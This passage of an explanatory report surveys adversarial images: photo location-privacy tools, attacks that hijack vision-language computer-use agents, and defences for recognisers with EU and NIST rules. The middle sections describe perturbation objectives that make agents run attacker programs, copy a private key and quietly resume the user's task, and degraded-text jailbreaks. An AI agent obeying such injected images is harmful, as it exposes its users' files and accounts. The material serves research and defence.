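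Erasing the clues is more honest than adding false ones, but it protects far less. When Shi and colleagues removed the revealing details and filled the gaps with neutral content, GPT-5-mini still placed 44% of the photographs within 25 km of their true location, compared with 48.4% before. The remaining clues were true and still pointed to the right city. GeoShift works better because its false clues support one another.

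Protecting a photograph this way also means sharing the original with an outside company. GeoShield, as tested, sends it to GPT-4o, and both versions of GeoShift send it to Google's image editor. Shi and colleagues hope to run everything on the user's own device. They also suggest a simpler tool that only warns people when a photograph is likely to reveal where they are. This tool would not falsify the picture, but the user would have to decide whether to post it.

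## Images that make AI assistants disclose their users' data

An outsider can use an image to turn a vision-language model that operates a computer against its own user. Such an assistant, usually called an agent, takes a screenshot, decides on the next step, and then clicks, types or runs a program, using the user's own files, logins and permissions. The image can reach the user's screen through an advertisement, a social media post or a desktop background, and an agent misled by it could open private documents and send them elsewhere.

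The simplest way to hide an instruction in a picture is to write it there, perhaps in tiny or pale letters. The same picture can then work on any model that reads text well enough, but a program that extracts text from images may also find the instruction. An optimised perturbation contains no words for such a program to find, but it may have no effect on a model it was not computed for.

### Malicious image patches

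In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) computed such perturbations against agents that operate Windows. In these agents, a parser draws numbered boxes around the buttons, text and pictures on the screen and describes them in words. A vision-language model receives this description, the marked screenshot, the user's request and notes on earlier steps, and writes a short program, which a third component runs.

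The attacker controls one picture, which covers about a seventh of the screen. They cannot change the request, the agent's instructions or anything else on the screen, but they have the model's parameters. If s is the marked screenshot and y is the full text of the program the attacker wants, they

choose δ to minimise loss(model(text, resize(s + δ)), y)

with δ equal to zero outside the picture and no entry larger than ε. The group used PGD and rounded the result to whole pixel values after each step, so that the perturbation would survive in an ordinary image file. They also checked that the parser still drew the same boxes.

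The model has to write the program exactly. One of the group's two programs was 33 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and each correct token has a 90% probability, it gets the whole program right only about 3% of the time. The group therefore continued until every correct token had a probability above 99%.

One program overloaded the computer and the other opened an explicit website, but neither took any data. The group assumes that a patch could just as well trigger other actions the agent can take. This is plausible because the method does not depend on what the program does.

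Most tests used Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta, in its 11-billion-parameter version. A patch computed for one request and one screen always worked in that situation. With other requests on the same screen it worked 31 to 100% of the time, but it never worked on a different screen. The group then computed patches for 12 requests and 12 screens at once, which took up to 28,000 steps instead of 3,000 at most. The table shows how often these patches worked in new situations, first when the agent always chose the most probable token and then when it chose at random:

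| New situation | Most probable token | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| New requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| New requests, screens and parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| New screens, several steps into a task | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The new screens were similar to the old ones. The desktop icons moved but never covered the patch, and the malicious post always came first in the feed. A post further down the page, or only half visible, would be a harder test.

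Changing the model was a much bigger obstacle to the attack. The group computed one patch for three versions of Llama 3.2 together, and it worked at least 92% of the time on each. It failed on a fourth version from the same family that was as large as one of the three.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that low success rates could still matter. If hundreds of millions of people use agents, one success in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. This argument holds only if enough of those people use a model the attacker has prepared for, because the results suggest that the attack almost always succeeds on some models and fails on the rest. Aichberger and colleagues also suggest that a patch could spread like a computer worm by making an agent share the post that contains it, but they did not test this.

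### Copying a private key

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, came closer to real disclosure. Their 15 goals included copying the user's private key, a file that can give access to other computers, into a folder meant for the attacker. Other goals were to change settings, delete files or stop services. The researchers put a computed patch on a web page, gave five agents harmless tasks that involved the page, and followed what happened in 600 trials:

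| Stage | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the attacker's command | 84.5% |
| The agent's software accepted it as an action | 47.0% |
| The computer ended up in the intended state | 20.3% |

The most vulnerable agent completed the attack in 55.8% of its trials. Another wrote the command every time but never carried it out, because it clicked in the wrong places or strayed from the task. In one successful run, the agent copied the target file and then resumed installing the program the user had requested, so a user who checked only whether the installation had worked would not have noticed the attack.

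The 20.3% includes sabotage as well as theft, and a file copied to another folder has not yet left the computer. The test also made the attack easier in one way, because every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands.

Each patch was computed on the model it attacked, and its effect depended heavily on its position. In a separate test, a patch produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position on the page and in none of 96 attempts at eight nearby positions. The attack might well fail if the user's browser window were a different size.

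### Cisco's degraded text

Researchers at Cisco, a network equipment company, combined written instructions with perturbations. In their first study, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of text in 12 font sizes. They told four models to follow the instructions in the picture, with the providers' extra safety filters switched off for the three commercial ones. They also measured how far each picture x was from its text p in an embedding space shared by images and text:

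d = ‖ E(x)/‖E(x)‖ − T(p)/‖T(p)‖ ‖

E and T are the image and text encoders. Both embeddings have length 1 after the division, so d² = 2 − 2cos(E(x), T(p)), and a smaller distance means a higher cosine similarity. When the letters grew from 6 to 20 pixels, the average distance fell from 1.265 to 1.115, raising the similarity from 0.20 to 0.38. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 1.2% of the requests at the smaller size and 16.4% at the larger one. Across all font sizes, the correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the model and the encoder.

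Much of this may simply reflect legibility. Above 10 pixels, the distance kept falling but the models did not comply more often. Claude complied with 21.6% of the requests at 10 pixels and 18.0% at 28.

The second study tested whether reducing the distance would itself make an attack work. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, started with text that was tiny, blurred or rotated. On four surrogate encoders, they computed a perturbation of up to 32 steps out of 255 that moved each picture closer to its text. They chose 50 requests that GPT-4o and Claude had obeyed as plain text but not as degraded pictures, so both models started at 0%. Afterwards they obeyed the following shares:

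| Degradation | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text turned by 90 degrees | 16% | 22% |
| Heavy blur | 10% | 28% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 8% | 14% |
| 8-pixel letters | 10% | 8% |
| 6-pixel letters | 2% | 2% |

The perturbation made some text readable to the model, but this did not always help the attacker. With 6-pixel letters, the number of requests GPT-4o failed to read fell from 35 to 10, but the number it refused rose from 10 to 28. In other cases the model refused less often, as when Claude's refusals of rotated text fell from 27 to 19. Mistral Large 3 obeyed 86% of the pictures with blur, noise and low contrast before the perturbation and 74% after it.

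A general success rate cannot be estimated from these 50 requests, because the researchers picked cases that had failed before. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and the study has no comparison with random noise of the same size. Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels*, a blog post about the second study, presents the pictures as a way past filters that extract text, but the researchers acknowledge in the paper that they did not test any detection-based defence.

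These attacks succeeded on models the researchers could not inspect, but the success was with harmful requests, and neither study gave a model any private data to disclose. In the first study, the models had also been told to obey the picture, whereas an attacker's picture would have to compete with the user's own request.

### CrossMPI and the user's question

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CrossMPI, a method that alters only the picture but is meant to make the model answer the attacker's question instead of the user's.

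Let Hₗ(p, x) be the model's internal representation of question p and picture x at layer l. The attacker chooses another question p′ and picture x′, and looks for the perturbation that would

minimise Σₗ ‖Hₗ(p, x + δ) − Hₗ(p′, x′)‖²

Two further terms favour the attacker's answer and penalise fine noise. The sum runs over three middle layers, where the model combines the question with the picture. The group found these layers by changing either the wording of a question or its meaning and looking for layers that reacted mainly to the meaning.

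With an average budget of 16 steps out of 255, CrossMPI had an average success rate of 66.36% on models other than the surrogate, the model used to compute the perturbation. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six targets, it succeeded only 13 to 29% of the time, even though the surrogate was that model's direct predecessor. The group reported results from the best surrogate for each target, which an attacker would not know in advance.

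The attacker must know the user's exact question, which is realistic for a standard request such as "summarise this page" but not for most others. It is also unclear how often the attack really changed the question the model answered. In one test, the attacker's question was which animal the picture showed, and the target picture showed a sheep. A model that answers "sheep" may be answering the attacker's question, or it may only have recognised a sheep. The tests did not involve an agent or private files.

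### What has changed since 2024

Aichberger's patch failed on a fourth model, which is consistent with an earlier and much larger study. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models. Its images always made the attacked model give harmful answers to many different requests, but had little or no effect on other models. Computing an image on eight models at once did not help, and neither did attacking a model that shared an image encoder or a language model with the target.

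Schaeffer and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred only between models that were near-copies of each other. When models had the same starting point and overlapping training data, an image made to attack one raised the harmfulness score of the others' answers from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. An image optimized against eight very similar surrogates together raised the score close to the maximum on most such targets. The researchers stressed that they had not shown transferable attacks to be impossible.

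Later studies did find some. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a single image that makes commercial models answer requests they should refuse. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, set themselves an easier goal, which was to make a model describe a different picture from the one a person sees. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered product and profile photographs so that an agent would click on the attacker's offer. The table compares success on models that the researchers had not used to compute the image:

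| What the image had to do | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Make an agent run an exact program | Another version of Llama 3.2 | Failed |
| Make an agent click on a chosen offer | Closely related models | 81–94% |
| Make an agent click on a chosen offer | Other model families | 4.5–24% |
| Obtain answers a model should refuse | Commercial models | 32% on average |
| Change what a model sees | Ten commercial models | 77% on average |

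The tests differ too much for an exact ranking, but the broad pattern makes sense. Models that share visual features can misidentify a scene in the same way. Triggering a program or a click requires a precise output, and models differ more in how they turn an image into that output. The claim that image attacks do not transfer between these models is therefore out of date for image recognition, and only partly out of date for producing text the models would otherwise refuse to produce. It still largely holds for the commands needed to steal a file.

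Altered images can also mislead the AI assistants that ordinary people use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which the normal browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all described an altered picture of a pizza as elephants.

Visible attacks may be more effective at making an agent act. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that pages with deceptive pop-ups, selected for their success against one model, compromised agents built on two others 84 to 95% of the time. A person watching the screen could spot a pop-up, but people use agents partly to avoid having to watch.

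### Limits on what an agent may do

These attacks all succeeded in tests, and none of the studies documents a real theft using a computed image. Liu's group used isolated machines with made-up files, and Han's group swapped the photographs inside its own browser, so no shop or customer received them.

A real attacker would need the agent's model or a very good surrogate, a picture that the agent looks at, and an agent with access to something worth stealing. The first condition is easy to meet for open models, which anyone can download. *MIRAGE* (2026), another study of attacks on web agents, points out that more and more people run these models on their own computers. The condition is much harder to meet for a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

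The user or the agent's developer has most control over the last condition. An agent that only summarises web pages does not need access to private keys, and without that access it cannot copy them, even if an image fools its model. Liu and colleagues recommend separating an agent's privileges in this way, running it in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the system), and asking the user to confirm commands that copy files or change settings. Aichberger and colleagues advise people to avoid such agents for now, or to run them only on a virtual machine without sensitive data. They also propose a separate checker that receives the user's request and the planned action but not the screen, so the image cannot fool it too.

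These measures have an advantage over trying to make the model itself robust, for instance by adversarial training, because they work whatever the picture looks like. But neither group measured how much they would help. An agent that isn't allowed to open files or send messages is also less useful, and a user who has to confirm every step may start approving steps without reading them.

Checks on risky actions also miss attacks whose actions look harmless. Han's group tested a tool that rates the risk of each action before the agent carries it out. The attack succeeded 91.9% of the time both with and without the tool, since a shopping agent is supposed to click on products. A confirmation step would help there only if the user noticed that the product was wrong. Otherwise, the agent could complete the order, and the seller would normally receive the user's name and address.

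## Making recognition systems harder to fool

Developers can limit the damage from a misleading image by restricting what an AI agent may do. This helps less with face recognisers and person detectors, because the wrong answer is itself the damage, so researchers have mostly tried to make these models harder to fool.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. Mądry and colleagues described it as a minimum over a maximum:

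choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

with no entry of δ larger than ε. The maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst perturbation of each picture, and the minimum is ordinary training on the results. In practice, the computer takes a batch of pictures, runs a few steps of PGD on them against the current network, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and moves on to the next batch. It has to repeat the attack every time because the worst perturbation changes with the parameters.

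The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry's group trained networks using a single gradient-sign step with large perturbations allowed, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations this produced but had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD). The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture the same label.

The method makes a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. The group's CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of these correctly after normal training, while the robust version described earlier classified 87.3% correctly. The method also takes far more computing. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one.

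RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust models with AutoAttack. The table compares RobustBench results at ε = 8, including those for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

| Pictures | Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry's method | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best robust model | 93.7% | 73.7% |
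| CIFAR-100 | Best robust model | 75.2% | 42.7% |

The table understates how much ordinary accuracy robust CIFAR-10 models give up, because its undefended model is an old one. The best robust model, from Bartoldson's group, is only about one point less accurate than that model, but Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. On ImageNet, 30 robust models averaged 46.7% under attack with ε = 4. On unaltered photographs they averaged 73.1%, while the best ordinary model reached 91.0%. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design, as the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

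Bartoldson's group trained its model on 300 million artificial pictures, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The group predicted from smaller experiments that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing. Even getting close to that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. People also scored only about 90% on the altered pictures, because some perturbations changed the tiny pictures so much that their original labels no longer fitted.

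None of these figures is for face recognition, where the best systems already make far fewer errors and losing several points of accuracy would matter a great deal. The budget is also smaller than the 16 steps common in photo protection, and a model trained against one budget may fail when an attacker slightly exceeds it.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks follow a gradient, so a defence can appear to work only because it hides the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found that seven relied on hiding the gradient, and they broke six of these completely and the other partly. Adversarial training did not rely on hiding the gradient, and they could not disprove the results Mądry and colleagues had reported for it.

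One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.65 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. A small change usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye's group used the real encoding to calculate the network's output, but a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy from 50% to 0%. The defence's developers had also combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced that to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone.

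Another defence resized and padded each picture at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable for an attacker. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought that attacking many more random choices at once would be computationally impossible. Athalye's group used expectation over transformation, averaging the gradient over random resizings, and reduced accuracy to zero.

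Masked gradients often leave signs in a developer's own test results. An attack that takes one gradient step should not do better than one that takes many, and a black-box attack should not do better than a white-box one. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since they can replace the whole picture. If the results break any of these rules, the attack has probably got stuck. For the combined version of thermometer encoding, perturbations transferred from another model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%.

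### Attacks adapted to the defence

By 2020, developers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs knowing how the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences tested this way from leading conferences and substantially weakened every one. Most turned out to add no robustness.

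The developers of the thirteen defences had often tested them with an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr's group needed no new techniques, and its attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They mostly followed the gradient of the complete defence, including any steps that prepared the image, and used a loss function that accurately measured whether the attack had succeeded. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so the group concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test.

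RobustBench automates most of its testing but also accepts adaptive attacks from outside researchers. MeanSparse, an addition to Bartoldson's model, seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%, but such an attack, adapted to MeanSparse, reduced accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below that of the model without the addition.

### What a fair test requires

Athalye and colleagues ask developers to make testable claims, such as 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker with ε = 0.031. If developers keep parts of the system secret, the attacker should still know its design and training method and be able to send it inputs. Limiting the attacker's computing time proves little, since a model is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

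The tester should design the attack after the defence is final, and redesign it if the defence changes. They should count a picture as safe only if it withstands every attack they try. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the pictures, the model is 50% accurate against either one alone, but an attacker who can use both reduces its accuracy to zero.

The operator of a recogniser can change it after a photograph has been altered, so a fair test of a protection tool has to include an operator who knows the tool and has adapted to it.

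### A guarantee from random noise

A defense that passes careful tests may still fail against a better attack found later. A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved one for a method others had proposed. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

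Suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a share p of noisy copies, and p is more than half. Then no perturbation with an L₂ size below

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) converts a share into a distance along the bell curve: a share p of the curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its middle. For p = 0.9 that distance is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5

radius = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64

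The proof works out how much damage a perturbation could do in the worst case. Adding δ to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖₂. The winning label loses most copies if the boundary between it and the other labels is flat and at right angles to the shift. Even then, its share is still

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 could reduce the share from 90% to no lower than 75%, so the label would still have a majority. At size 0.64, the share could fall to 50%, and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof holds for any classifier, so it would also cover a face recogniser's decision about whether two pictures match.

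Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the software estimates a cautious lower limit for it from a sample of noisy copies. This leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. It allows a change of 163 steps out of 255 in one pixel value, or 16 steps in each of a hundred values. It allows only 0.4 of a step per value if the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture. A perturbation that changes every value by 16 steps is therefore 38 times too large for the guarantee.

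Printed glasses are further outside the radius. If they cover 6.5% of the same picture and change each value there by 100 steps, the perturbation has a size of about 39, or 60 times the radius. To cover it with p = 0.9, a developer would need a σ of about 30, and no face would be recognisable under noise 30 times as large as the difference between black and white.

Even small radii were costly on ImageNet. The middle column gives the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee at that radius:

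| Radius | Correct and guaranteed | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### Cleaning the picture first

Purification cleans the picture before it reaches the recogniser and leaves the recogniser unchanged. A diffusion purifier does this by adding noise to the picture and then redrawing it. Some of the perturbation survives if the purifier adds too little noise, but if it adds too much, the redrawn picture will contain invented details, which is a particular problem for faces.

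The early purifiers did badly once attackers took them into account. PixelDefend, which used another kind of image generator, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack. Athalye's group used an approximate gradient to attack the purifier and classifier together, and reduced the accuracy to 9%. For a similar purifier called Defense-GAN, the group found adversarial examples that its generator could have produced, which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN's purification was imperfect, and the group's best attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

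Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack because computing a gradient through all their steps often takes more memory than the computer has. In the tests of transfer between purifiers described earlier, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the gradient through a simpler diffusion process and averaging over its random noise.

These attackers designed their pictures to withstand purification. A photograph that is already online can't be reworked in this way, and in the location tests described earlier, purification removed most of the error that the protection had added. A purifier can therefore be weak against a skilled attacker but still useful against people who only wanted to protect a picture.

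### One set of clothes against nine defences

Developers have also mostly tested defences against printed patterns on small patches. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the detector. It helped against a patch of the usual size, but not against one that was 1.5 times as wide and high and computed to account for the defence.

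A person can't easily carry a huge board, so the researchers printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers. They computed the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a person, seen from many angles, and repeatedly shifted it slightly so that it would work on bodies of different shapes. They filmed two people turning in circles 4 metres from the camera. They counted an attack as successful if the detector, Faster R-CNN, drew no sufficiently accurate box around the person with a confidence above 0.5.

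One set of clothes used a pattern computed only on the undefended detector. Another used a pattern computed on three versions at once: the undefended detector, one with adversarial training and one with the limit on strong signals. The table gives the success rates for some of the defences:

| Defence | Clothes computed on the undefended detector | Clothes computed on three versions |
|---|---|---|
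| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| Masking areas of dense detail | 25% | 70% |
| Smoothing abrupt changes | 28% | 83% |
| Adding a computed frame to the picture | 73% | 81% |
| Limiting strong internal signals | 95% | 98% |

The second set defeated all nine defences at least 65% of the time. Two programs trained to find patches did not change the success rate, presumably because they did not recognise a whole outfit as a patch.

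Seven of the nine defences were not used to compute the second pattern, but all nine protected the same detector, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The clothes also worked less well from the side, where less of the pattern is visible, and, against some defences, at a distance. Only two people wore the clothes, so the exact percentages matter less than the large difference between the two columns.

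Adversarial training stopped almost all the attacks when the attacker had not prepared for it, even though the developers had trained the detector on faint pixel changes and not on clothes. It stopped only about a third of the attacks when the attacker had prepared for it.

### Who loses from a sturdier recogniser

Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore perturbations, regardless of who made them or why. It could help a bank's face check reject an impostor wearing glasses designed to fool it, but the same improvement could let a company identify people who altered their photographs to stay out of its database.

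The improvement may even work better against people seeking privacy than against impostors, because an impostor can try a new pattern after a failure, while someone who posted an altered portrait three years ago cannot. The clothes study also suggests this, although it tested detection, not identification.

The conflict is much weaker when a system only checks whether someone is who they claim to be. A bank's genuine customers want it to recognise them, so a more robust system harms only impostors. The bank can also raise its match threshold, limit the number of attempts or ask for a second form of identification, none of which helps anyone search a database of scraped faces.

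A search through such a database is different because the person in the photograph may have good reason to avoid a match. Still, a less robust recogniser protects them poorly, and its errors can also harm bystanders. The law should decide whether to allow the search, rather than leaving the outcome to whatever weaknesses a recogniser happens to have.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance and sets no minimum level of robustness. It lists the main defences against evasion that have remained effective: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour. NIST warns that these defences reduce accuracy and increase computing time, and it leaves organisations to decide which properties matter most for a given use.

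Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion"). The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack, so a developer could not tell from the text whether 74% would be enough. It also makes no exception for people who alter their own pictures.

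These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days before that date. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the new date is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, law enforcement and border management among the uses with that date. For AI that serves as a safety component in products under other EU rules, the date is August 2, 2028.

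Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face captured by a street camera. It excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so an ordinary face check at a bank is not high-risk on that ground. Article 15 will therefore require robustness mainly in systems that some people have reasons to avoid being recognized by, even though almost everyone would benefit from robustness in the simple identity checks it leaves out.

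Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. If regulators enforce the ban, it will protect people whose photographs were never altered as well as those whose alterations no longer work.
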